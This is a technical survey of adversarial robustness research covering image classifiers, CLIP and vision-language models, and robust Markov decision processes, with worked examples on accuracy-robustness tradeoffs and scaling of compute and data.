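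Hoak and colleagues also left out seven networks whose first layers imitate primary visual cortex, because AutoAttack didn't run on them. They suspect that masked gradients had made such networks look more robust than they are. This could affect Feather and colleagues' finding that the metamers of one such network were much less recognizable than those of another network with the same measured robustness.

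Experiments that train networks for similarity to human vision give stronger evidence than correlations across existing models. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* reports that using neural data to guide a network's training makes it more robust. As with Ganz and colleagues' gradients, making a particular part of a network more brain-like can improve robustness even if overall similarity predicts it poorly.

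### Similar features, different boundaries

A simple case shows how a network can respond to the right features and still disagree with people about categories. Suppose every photograph of a cat sits at 0 on a line and every photograph of a dog at 10. Adversarial training with a budget of 1 requires the network to answer "cat" up to 1 and "dog" from 9 onwards. Suppose also that people place the boundary at 5, network A at 2 and network B at 8. Both networks classify every photograph correctly under attack. Their gradients also point the same way as human perception, so a change that makes an image more dog-like for either network makes it more dog-like for people.

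A search for images on which the two networks disagree will find those between 2 and 8. People agree with B on the images below 5 and with A on those above, so each network matches them half the time. A third network with its boundary at 4 would agree with people on five-sixths of these images, because the search didn't target that network's errors. Real images differ in thousands of ways, so every network can have its own errors. Photographs are also much farther apart than the usual perturbation budgets.

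Reznik and colleagues suggest training classifiers to model what images in each class look like, as well as which label each image has. This would give the classifiers some guidance in the regions between photographs, where adversarial training provides none. In a 2020 study by Golan and colleagues, such classifiers predicted human judgments of small images better than purely label-based ones did, but nobody has yet shown that they produce more human-like decision boundaries on ImageNet.

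## How much accuracy does robustness cost, and why?

Adversarially trained image classifiers usually misclassify more unaltered images than ordinary ones do. This accuracy gap has shrunk over the years, and researchers disagree about whether it can disappear.

### The size of the loss

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust models listed on RobustBench with that of ordinary models. The gaps below are averages in percentage points:

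| Test | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to same or similar design | Gap to exactly the same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |

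The measured loss of accuracy depends heavily on which ordinary model the robust one is compared with. The best ordinary models often have newer designs or more training data, so the gap isn't due to robustness alone. Comparing networks of the same design is fairer, but Bunzel had exact matches for only 90 models and used similar networks for 94 others.

One of these substitutes looks wrong. For the most robust CIFAR-100 model, the reported gap implies an ordinary accuracy of 95.34%, which is the figure Bunzel uses for the substitute network on CIFAR-10. A similar network gets 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The 17.5-point average is therefore probably too high, and the 14.0 points from ten exact matches is a safer estimate.

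Comparing a robust model with an ordinary one of the same architecture still leaves some uncertainty about how much accuracy is lost. Bunzel reports 96.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, while RobustBench lists one at 94.8%. Many robust models also train on millions of generated images that the ordinary ones did not have, so the comparison understates the loss.

In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy was 1.1 points lower than that of the ordinary network on the same list, but its robust accuracy was 73.7 points higher, so it makes fewer errors overall if attackers alter more than about 1.5% of the images. On ImageNet, the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison had 78.8% clean accuracy and 62.1% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary model had 91.0% clean accuracy. If the ordinary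 model fails on every attacked image, the robust one makes fewer errors only when attackers alter more than about 16% of the images.

### A task where the conflict is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign the other 5%. Suppose there are also 100 weak features, each with a mean of 0.3 times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

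The average of the weak features has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so its sign gives the right label about 99.9% of the time. As in Tramèr and Boneh's similar model, an L-infinity adversary can flip the sign of this average but not that of the strong feature. With a budget of 0.6, the accuracy of the average falls to about 0.1%, while the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the strong feature stays at 95%.

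More generally, let the strong feature be right with probability $p$, and let the budget be at least twice the size of the weak features' mean. Any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ then satisfies

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For $p = 0.95$, the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. A classifier with 95% clean accuracy can also have 95% robust accuracy.

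The factor comes from examples that look the same but have different labels. If the adversary reverses the weak features of an example labelled +1 whose strong feature is right, the result looks like an unaltered example labelled −1 whose strong feature is wrong. Examples with a right strong feature make up 95% of attacked data, while examples with a wrong one make up only 5% of clean data. Accepting one point of clean error can therefore raise robust accuracy by up to 19 points. More training data wouldn't change this, because the conflict is in the distribution itself.

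### Are image classes too close together?

Zhang and colleagues based TRADES on splitting robust error into clean error and the errors an attack adds near the decision boundary. This split holds for every classifier, so it doesn't by itself imply a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. A trade-off arises when the boundary needed for clean accuracy passes close to many inputs.

In their example, the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label switches at regular intervals as wide as the attack budget. If both are 0.1, a classifier that follows every switch has a clean error of 0% but a robust error of 100%. A classifier that always predicts +1 has an error of 50% with or without an attack, and no classifier has a lower robust error.

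But if we keep the intervals at 0.1 and reduce the budget to 0.01, the adversary can fool the first classifier only near the nine switches. Its robust error is 18%, which is the lowest possible, so the trade-off disappears. The trade-off depends on how large the budget is compared with the distance between classes.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance between images with different labels in four datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest two such training images were 0.212 apart in L-infinity distance, about seven times the usual perturbation budget of 0.031. In SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the smallest distance was three times the budget after they excluded three duplicate or very noisy examples.

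If classes are more than twice the budget apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible image. This works because an allowed change leaves an image within the budget of its own class and more than the budget away from every other class. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, the classes overlap, and the budget is as large as the distance between each weak feature's means in the two classes.

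This is weaker evidence than it may seem. Two CIFAR-10 images are 0.212 apart if just one of their 3,072 values differs by 54 brightness levels out of 255, as happens in most pairs of photographs, even within a class. Constructing the ideal classifier also requires knowing every image that each class could contain. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, not the full distributions. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes tasks where a perfectly robust classifier exists and a simple algorithm learns to classify clean inputs perfectly, but learning to be robust takes more data.

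Small pixel changes don't fool people, so Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) infer in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that an accurate and robust classifier exists. Tsipras and colleagues, however, note that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore.

### Could more data or better training remove the loss?

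*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) attributes the lost accuracy to worse generalization. Its first evidence is that Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified every training image correctly, even under attack, but was less accurate on clean test images than an ordinary network. The network was therefore flexible enough to be both accurate and robust on the training data, and it lost accuracy only on new images.

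Raghunathan and colleagues' later paper shows that correct extra data can make a model worse. Suppose the true rule is $y = x_1 + x_3$, and the only training input is (0, 0, 1). The linear model with the smallest weights that fits this example has weights (0, 0, 1), which are wrong on $x_1$ but right on $x_2$. Now add the altered input (1, 1, 0) with its correct target, 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 1), which halves the error on $x_1$ but creates a new one on $x_2$. If $x_1$ has a variance of 1 and $x_2$ a variance of 10, and the inputs are independent with mean zero, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. With enough data to determine all three weights, the problem disappears.

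Yang and colleagues attribute more of the accuracy loss to training methods. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 99.8% clean accuracy on training images but 83.5% on test images, where an ordinary network reached 93.8%. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, to a TRADES network raised its robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3%. Its clean accuracy rose only from 84.5% to 84.7%, so dropout recovered little of the lost clean accuracy.

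Nakkiran offers another explanation, that robust classifiers may need to be more complex than ordinary ones. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, studied two classes with no limit on the classifier's complexity. They proved that adversarial training moves the decision boundary by at most a constant times the budget if the best boundary is smooth, or a constant times the square root of the budget if it has corners. The result assumes that one class becomes clearly more likely than the other away from the boundary. The version for finite data needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of input variables, so it offers no practical guarantee for images.

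These explanations make different predictions:

| Cause of the loss | With more data | With larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict in the distribution | Loss remains | Loss remains |
| Model too simple | Loss remains | Loss shrinks |
| Too little data | Loss shrinks | No clear prediction |
| Poor training methods | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

If training methods are the cause, better ones should reduce the loss even with the same data and model.

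Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether more training data widens or narrows the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary networks. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could help clean accuracy when data were scarce, but that robust networks fell behind ordinary ones as the training set grew. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap on CIFAR-10 shrank with more data. They also found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on MNIST, and attributed the different result to a better starting point for training.

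Later results suggest that much of the loss of accuracy comes from too little data. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained a transformer on CIFAR-10 alone and got 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. When 90% of the training images came from a diffusion model, the figures were 94.4% and 73.8%. Both rose by about 17 points, so a fixed conflict between clean and robust accuracy can't have caused the original shortfall. But Wu and colleagues did not train an ordinary transformer on the same images, so we don't know how much of the gap remained.

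Some loss of accuracy may still be unavoidable where classes overlap. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that a trade-off persists in its setting even with unlimited training tasks and examples. Gaussian classes always overlap, so the proof doesn't establish whether the trade-off is unavoidable for photographs.

### Attempts to get both

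Researchers have tried to raise clean accuracy without losing robustness by mixing classifiers, enlarging networks and adding data. The table compares some of the results under L-infinity attacks with a budget of 8/255:

| Classifier | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench leader, April 2026 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| Mixed classifier (MixedNUTS) | 95.2% | 69.7% | 83.1% | 41.8% |
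| Mixed classifier (adaptive smoothing) | 95.2% | 68.1% | 85.2% | 38.7% |
| Large transformer (Wu and colleagues) | 95.8% | 75.0% | 82.5% | 44.1% |

A mixed classifier combines the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one, for example by averaging their probabilities with a weight of 0.6 on the robust network. Suppose that on a clean image, the ordinary network gives the correct class a probability of 1, while the robust one gives it 0.45 and a wrong class 0.55. The average for the correct class is 0.67, so the ordinary network corrects the robust one's error. Under attack, suppose the ordinary network gives a wrong class a probability of 1. If the robust network gives the correct class 0.9, the average is 0.54 and the answer is still right, but if it gives only 0.7, the average is 0.42 and the attack succeeds. Mixing therefore works best when the robust network is more confident in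 its correct answers than in its errors.

On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS has almost eight points higher clean accuracy than the leading model on RobustBench, and its robust accuracy is less than one point lower. It can't remove a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy that comes from the data distribution, because a mixture is still a classifier and the bound of Tsipras and colleagues applies to it too.

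Wu and colleagues' transformer beats the RobustBench leaders on both clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, enlarging the model raised clean accuracy from 94.4% to 94.8% and robust accuracy from 71.3% to 72.2%. Training the larger model five times as long raised robust accuracy to 75.0% and clean accuracy to 95.8%. That clean accuracy is slightly higher than that of the ordinary network Mądry and colleagues used in 2017, but the best ordinary models reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 96.1% on CIFAR-100.

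*Robust Alignment* (2026) had the highest mean of clean and robust accuracy among ten methods compared on CIFAR-100, all using a small network. This mean is the accuracy if attackers altered half of all images, so it may be a poor guide for a system that rarely faces attacks.

### Caution about cases that never occur

DRO similarly loses accuracy when its uncertainty set contains distributions that never occur. Suppose it rains on 10% of days, and a forecaster must give the same probability of rain every day, scored by squared loss. If the uncertainty set allows rain on 5% to 25% of days, the forecast with the smallest worst-case risk is 25%. If the set allows any share from 0% to 100%, that forecast is 50%, regardless of the past data.

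If the true share stays at 10%, the best forecast has an expected loss of 0.09, and these forecasts add 0.0225 and 0.16 to it. Minimax regret would give a forecast of 15% for the narrower set, but still 50% for the wider one. Always forecasting 50% requires no knowledge of the weather, just as Zhang and colleagues' most robust classifier ignores its input.

Some caution is worth the accuracy it loses. *From Data to Decisions* (2017) studies how to predict a decision's cost from a limited sample. A larger radius makes the true cost less likely to exceed the prediction, but also makes the prediction less accurate. Any method that ever predicts a lower cost than the paper's form of DRO must have a higher risk of underestimating the true cost, at least in large samples. This result concerns sampling error, so it doesn't justify a larger radius to guard against shifts that won't happen.

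In adversarial training, much of the accuracy loss can come from guarding against very rare changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares robustness to every allowed change with robustness to nearly all of them, for two Gaussian classes. Suppose each input has 10,000 dimensions with unit noise in each, the class centres lie 2 from the boundary, and changes may have an L2 length of up to 1. Clean accuracy is 97.7%. Accuracy falls to 84.1% if predictions must stay correct under every allowed change, but only to 97.6% if they must stay correct under 99% of them, because a random change in so many dimensions hardly moves an input towards the boundary. Guarding against the remaining 1% is unnecessary if changes are random, but an attacker would look for those changes.

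## How much compute and data does robustness need?

Adversarial training usually takes several times as much compute per step as ordinary training, and it needs more data to do well on new images. On CIFAR-10, researchers have trained on hundreds of millions of generated images, and the best networks still misclassify about a quarter of attacked test images.

### The cost of one training step

Compute can be measured in forward passes, each being one run of the network on a batch of images. Computing the gradient for the pixels alone takes about as much compute as one forward pass, and the full backward pass needed to update the weights takes about as much as two. An ordinary training step therefore takes about three units, and each attack step takes about two. With ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), an update takes 20 + 3 = 23 units, or 7.7 times as much as an ordinary training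 step. A common shortcut counts each attack step as a full training step, which gives 11 times.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, get a factor of nine because they use TRADES, which also needs predictions on the clean images:

| Part of the update | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Clean predictions for the attack to move away from | 1 |
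| Ten attack steps | 20 |
| Predictions on clean and altered images for the loss | 2 |
| Backward pass through both sets of images | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

Dividing 27 by the usual three gives nine. Reusing the first set of clean predictions would save one pass.

### Cheaper attacks and catastrophic overfitting

One backward pass can compute gradients for both the pixels and the weights. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2019) used this to update the perturbation and the network at the same time. The method repeats each batch several times so that the perturbation can grow, but makes correspondingly fewer passes through the data, so it takes about as much compute as ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, it matched the robustness of PGD training.

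Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, went back to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) but started its single step from a random point within the limit. They trained a CIFAR-10 model to 45% accuracy against PGD attacks in six minutes, compared with ten hours for "free" training. Some of the speedup came from general techniques for fast training.

Single-step training can lead to *catastrophic overfitting*, in which accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero within a short stretch of training while accuracy under the single-step attack stays high or rises. Suppose the loss at a fraction $t$ of the budget is $4t(1-t)$. The slope at the original image is positive, so FGSM jumps to the edge of the budget, where the loss is zero. The loss halfway there is 1, but training never uses that point, so its updates don't target the loss there.

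*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compares four single-step methods on CIFAR-10. With a budget of 2/255, all four had between 71% and 76% accuracy under AutoAttack. With 12/255, two of them collapsed:

| Single-step method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 80.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with a random start | 61.7% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with stronger noise | 62.6% | 30.2% |
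| A step based on a different norm, without noise | 71.1% | 32.1% |

A random start therefore does not reliably protect against failure at large perturbation budgets. Anyone who monitored only clean accuracy would choose plain FGSM, which has no robustness.

### Robust overfitting

*Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that when networks are trained with a strong attack, robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then gradually declines, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Ordinary networks can usually train for much longer without losing test accuracy. Stopping PGD training at the peak matched nearly all the improvements that newer methods had claimed over it.

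This *robust overfitting* differs from catastrophic overfitting, in which a stronger attack succeeds even on the training images. Here the network does resist attacks on the images it has seen, so more data should help. Wu and colleagues trained on 50 million generated images and used the last saved network rather than stopping early.

### Why robust learning can need more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a task in which each input is the label, +1 or −1, plus independent noise. Suppose each example has 10,000 inputs, the noise has a standard deviation of 5, and an adversary may change each input by 0.25. A linear classifier whose weights are a single training example multiplied by its label will classify over 99.9% of new clean examples correctly, because the noise mostly cancels out over so many inputs.

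The classifier's accuracy under attack is about 50%. The correct class typically scores 10,000, but the adversary can lower that score by about 10,200. It can do this because the weights are mostly noise, and their absolute values add up to about 40,700. Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights and raises robust accuracy to about 99.9%.

If the noise grows with the fourth root of the number of input dimensions, one example is still enough for clean accuracy, but the number of examples needed for robustness grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. With 10,000 times as many dimensions, robust learning needs 100 times as many examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can improve on this growth by more than a logarithmic factor.

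The result depends on the data. In a second task, every unaltered input is exactly +1 or −1, so a classifier that first rounds each input to the nearer value undoes the attack and needs no extra examples. This may help explain why robustness is easier to achieve on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, than on colour photographs.

### Parameters and smoothness

A network may also need more parameters to fit its data smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered models that fit noisy training labels more closely than the true pattern would, which means that they have partly memorized the noise. The *Lipschitz constant* of a model is the most its output can change per unit of distance between inputs. For $n$ examples with $d$ inputs each and a model with $p$ parameters, they proved that, under mild conditions and up to constants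 and logarithms,

$$\text{Lipschitz constant}\;\gtrsim\;\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each. About 50,000 parameters can be enough to fit them, but the formula then puts the constant at about 55 or higher. Lowering that bound to 1 takes about 154 million parameters.

The law gives only a necessary condition, so a large network can still be far from smooth. It also covers only models that memorize their training data. A network trained once on each of 100 million generated images may not fit them closely enough for the law to apply.

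### A scaling law for CIFAR-10

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness depends on both data and network size. They trained eight networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million images from diffusion models and similar generators. They measured the quality of the images by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images that is zero when the two match. For perfect images, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the test loss under attack as

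$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}}+0.48$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. A second fit converts this loss into robust accuracy, at roughly $1.26-0.75L$. Even with unlimited parameters and images, the loss stays at 0.48, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%. With images from the best generator they had, the floor rises to about 0.56 and the ceiling falls to about 84%.

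The fit led to better use of compute. It recommends increasing the size of the network and the number of images at roughly the same rate, and it showed that the previous best network was too large for its data. With the same compute, a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.7% for the earlier one with 267 million. Their largest run trained a network of 366 million parameters on 500 million generated images, some of them repeated, with real images mixed in. It reached 73.7%, close to what the law gives for that size. (This is the network that led RobustBench in April 2026.)

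Further progress by this route would take far more compute. According to the fitted exponents, ten times as much compute removes only about a quarter of the remaining distance to the ceiling, and halving that distance takes roughly 370 times as much. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human-level performance would require about 10^30 operations, compared with a little over 10^21 for their record run. That would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024.

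Both the ceiling and the compute estimate are extrapolations far beyond the data. With the published constants, the law gives an accuracy of about 89% at 10^30 operations and never quite reaches the human estimate of 90.5%. Another formula from the same paper, fitted to the same kind of data, has a loss floor of 0.52, which implies an accuracy ceiling of about 87%. The law also describes only one family of networks and one training method, so a better method could have a different ceiling.

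The later transformer by Wu and colleagues reached 75.0%, a gain of 1.3 points. At the speed they report, training it would take about 43 hours on a TPU v4-256, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. For a smaller transformer, replacing a tenth of the real training images with generated ones raised accuracy under PGD by almost six points. Training only on generated images worked nearly as well as the best mixture of real and generated ones.

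### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

The ceiling may be below 100% because some attacks change what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three members of their own team to classify the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. They averaged about 64% on the attacked images, around 25 points less than on the originals. If they classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average over the whole test set would be 90.5%.

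Because one person's error doesn't show that an image has lost its class, the team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers got it right, or if one person got it right with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, for example because the attack had given a horse the features of a dog. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and estimated human accuracy to 96.5%.

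The study supports the finding by Tramèr et al. on MNIST that a perturbation within the allowed budget can change the correct answer. Its numbers are less certain, because the three colleagues tested are a small sample and nobody checked the 7,371 images that the network classified "correctly", some of which may also have lost their original class. The attacks targeted this network, so the human figure doesn't measure how well people would do against attacks designed for them. A more robust network would also produce different attacked images, so the match between the human average and the predicted ceiling could be partly a coincidence.

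### Large vision and vision-language models

Researchers have rarely used extra training data to make models robust on larger photographs, as they have for CIFAR-10. Bunzel notes that 29 of 30 robust ImageNet models used no additional training data. The main recent exception is work on CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions and can then classify images into categories named in words.

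In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP model adversarially from the start on about 5.8 billion samples. They estimate that adversarial training usually takes five to ten times as much compute as ordinary training, and they reduced this by using two attack steps and very small images for the first 89% of the samples. An update with two attack steps takes about 2.3 times as much compute as an ordinary one. Training still took about a week on a TPU v4-512.

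It is much cheaper to fine-tune an existing model. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, adapted two CLIP models in two passes through ImageNet, using attacks that push an image away from its caption. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 for the attacks:

| CLIP model | Cost of adversarial training | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
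| Ordinary | None | 76.6% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned, smaller | 10 hours on one A100 processor | 51.9% | 19.6% |
| Fine-tuned, larger | 6 days on four A100s | 65.9% | 32.3% |
| Adversarial from the start | A week on a TPU v4-512 | 74.8% | 60.0% |

The models differ in size and data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of compute. Generating the captions for fine-tuning took another ten days on two A100s, 48 times the processor time needed to train the smaller model. A smaller captioning model generated captions in three days on one processor, and average robustness on 16 other datasets was almost the same.

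Training on more varied data helped most on tasks unlike ImageNet. On photographs of car models, Wang and colleagues' network, which was trained on billions of images, had 88.0% accuracy under attack, while the best of the four fine-tuned models in their comparison had 12.7%. But on satellite images it had only 5.0%, lower than three of the four fine-tuned models.

### Can ordinary data or inference compute replace adversarial training?

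Ordinary training on more data seems to help little. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, against attacks that included colour changes, geometric overlays and artistic renditions. With ten times as much data, the attacks succeeded 3.2 percentage points less often on average, but models trained on more data also tend to be larger. After the researchers separated the two factors, ten times the data accounted for a drop of only 0.5 points, and ten times the parameters for 12.5. At that rate, going from the smallest dataset to the largest would lower the success rate by about two points.

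None of these attacks used gradients, so they were much weaker than PGD. The ordinary CLIP model in the table was trained on 400 million captioned images and still misclassified every attacked ImageNet image.

Another possibility is to use more compute when the model runs. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Zaremba and colleagues in which longer reasoning made language models more resistant to many text attacks. Image attacks were harder to resist. Attacks designed for other models fooled a reasoning model on 46% of images, and still fooled it on 39% when it reasoned for as long as the test allowed.

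McDonald and colleagues suspected that reasoning helps only if the model can still make sense of the attacked image. They compared three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, with different amounts of adversarial training. The prompt told the model to trust a written description whenever the image conflicted with it, and they spent more compute by repeating the description. The table shows how many PGD steps an attacker needed on average, with a very large budget of 64/255:

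| Adversarial training | No description | Description repeated five times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Light fine-tuning | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Extensive | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The extra text helped the extensively trained model far more than the others. With a budget of 16/255, the lightly trained model also benefited, going from 18.8 attack steps to 27.2. These results measure the attacker's effort, and many of the attacks still succeeded.

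Tests with actual reasoning point the same way but are less clear. On 200 attacked images, reasoning before answering raised accuracy from 38.0% to 44.5% for the ordinary model and from 62.0% to 73.0% for the extensively trained one. McDonald and colleagues report that only the second gain is statistically significant, but the two gains differ by only nine images. Two much larger ordinary models, with 72 and 90 billion parameters, gained 5 and 0.5 points. In a newer model trained to reason at length, thousands of extra words of reasoning per image significantly improved robustness only after the part that processes images was adversarially fine-tuned. On this evidence, inference compute adds to the benefit of adversarial training but can't yet replace it.

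## How can an adversary choose the environments a reinforcement-learning agent trains in?

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to collect more of them. The environments in the uncertainty set may differ in how the world responds to actions, where the obstacles are, who the opponents are or what the task is. The agent's actions partly determine which situations it meets, so changing one rule can affect everything that happens later. Some environments may be impossible, meaning that no policy earns any reward in them, so the worst return is a poor guide for training. Most recent methods select environments with high regret instead.

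### Robust Markov decision processes

The standard model of such a problem is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of states, actions, a reward $r$ for each step, and transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, the chances of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The *return* is the sum of all rewards, where a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one, for some $\gamma$ below 1. The highest expected return from each state, $v(s)$, satisfies the Bellman equation:

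$$v(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\big]$$

Engineers usually have to estimate the transition probabilities from data. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) warn in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that the solution can be very sensitive to errors in these estimates.

Suppose a machine earns 1 a day at full speed and 0.5 at half speed, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. At half speed it never fails, but at full speed it has an estimated 10% chance of breaking down for good at the end of each day. Full speed is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 5.26, and half speed is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. If the true chance of a breakdown is 20%, full speed is worth only 3.57. The loss is large because the higher risk applies every day.

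A *robust MDP* replaces the estimated probabilities with a set of possible ones, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest worst-case return over that set. The idea dates from 1973, according to Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, derived a worst-case version of the Bellman equation:

$$v(s)=\max_a\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\big]$$

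If the machine's daily chance of a breakdown can be anywhere from 5% to 20%, the worst case is 20%, and the robust policy is to run at half speed.

One can solve the equation by putting any guess for $v$ into the right-hand side, computing a new $v$, and repeating. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ less than 1% of the original error remains after 50 passes. The extra work is computing the inner minimum, a small DRO problem for each state and action. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003) report in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that robustness adds practically no computation when a limit on KL divergence defines the sets.

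### Rectangularity

The worst-case equation takes a separate minimum for each state and action. This gives the right answer if the uncertainty set is *rectangular*, which means that the adversary's choice for one state and action doesn't limit its choices for the others. Iyengar describes this as a kind of independence assumption and warns that it isn't always appropriate.

Suppose a drone flies one leg east and one leg west, and earns 1 for each leg with a tailwind. On each leg, the wind blows from the west with probability $p$ and otherwise from the east, where $p$ is unknown but lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If $p$ is the same on both legs, the expected total is $p+(1-p)=1$ for any $p$. A rectangular adversary may choose $p$ separately for each leg, so it can use $p=0.1$ on the eastward leg and $p=0.9$ on the westward one, which lowers the expected total to 0.2.

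Dropping the assumption makes the problem much harder. Grand-Clément shows that even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The proof turns a map of cities into an environment where the agent has no choices to make and earns a reward of 1 whenever it is in its home city. The adversary chooses the routes, but the probabilities of arriving in any one city must sum to 1, which links its choices across cities. To keep the return low, it must delay each visit home as long as possible. The return reaches a certain minimum only if some tour visits every city exactly once, and deciding whether such a tour exists is a well-known NP-hard problem.

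A weaker form of rectangularity lets the adversary choose separately in each state but links its choices for different actions in the same state. Such links are common in practice, according to *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025). The worst-case equation then needs a small change, because the agent may do better by choosing its action at random. For convex sets, Grand-Clément proves that the equation holds for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the set is rectangular in at least this weaker sense.

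The shape of the set also determines whether an agent gains from learning about its environment as it acts. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, an agent chooses between two doors 100 times and earns a reward of 1 whenever it finds a prize.

| What the adversary may choose | Best guaranteed total | A policy that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| The contents behind each door separately | 0 | Any |
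| One probability $p$ that the prize is on the left, otherwise it is on the right | 50 | Pick a door at random every time |
| Left or right, the same for all 100 choices | 99.5 | Pick at random once, then use what that showed |

In the first case the adversary leaves both rooms empty, and in the second it sets $p$ to 0.5, so there is nothing useful to learn. Memory helps only in the third case. Grand-Clément shows that when a set is convex and rectangular by state, at least one optimal policy needs no memory.

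### Disturbances and random environments

The methods above need a list of every state, which is impossible to make for a robot with cameras and many joints. In 2017, Lerrel Pinto and colleagues introduced *robust adversarial reinforcement learning*, in which the adversary is a second neural network. It learns to apply forces that disturb a simulated robot, and its reward is the negative of the robot's reward. The two networks take turns training.

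The adversary's strength acts as a perturbation budget. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, tried this kind of training on a simulated hopping robot, letting the adversary add a torque to every joint at every time step. They raised the torque limit from 10% to 100% of the robot's own strength over 300 rounds of training. The adversary could then make hopping impossible, and the robot's reward stayed at zero for the rest of training.

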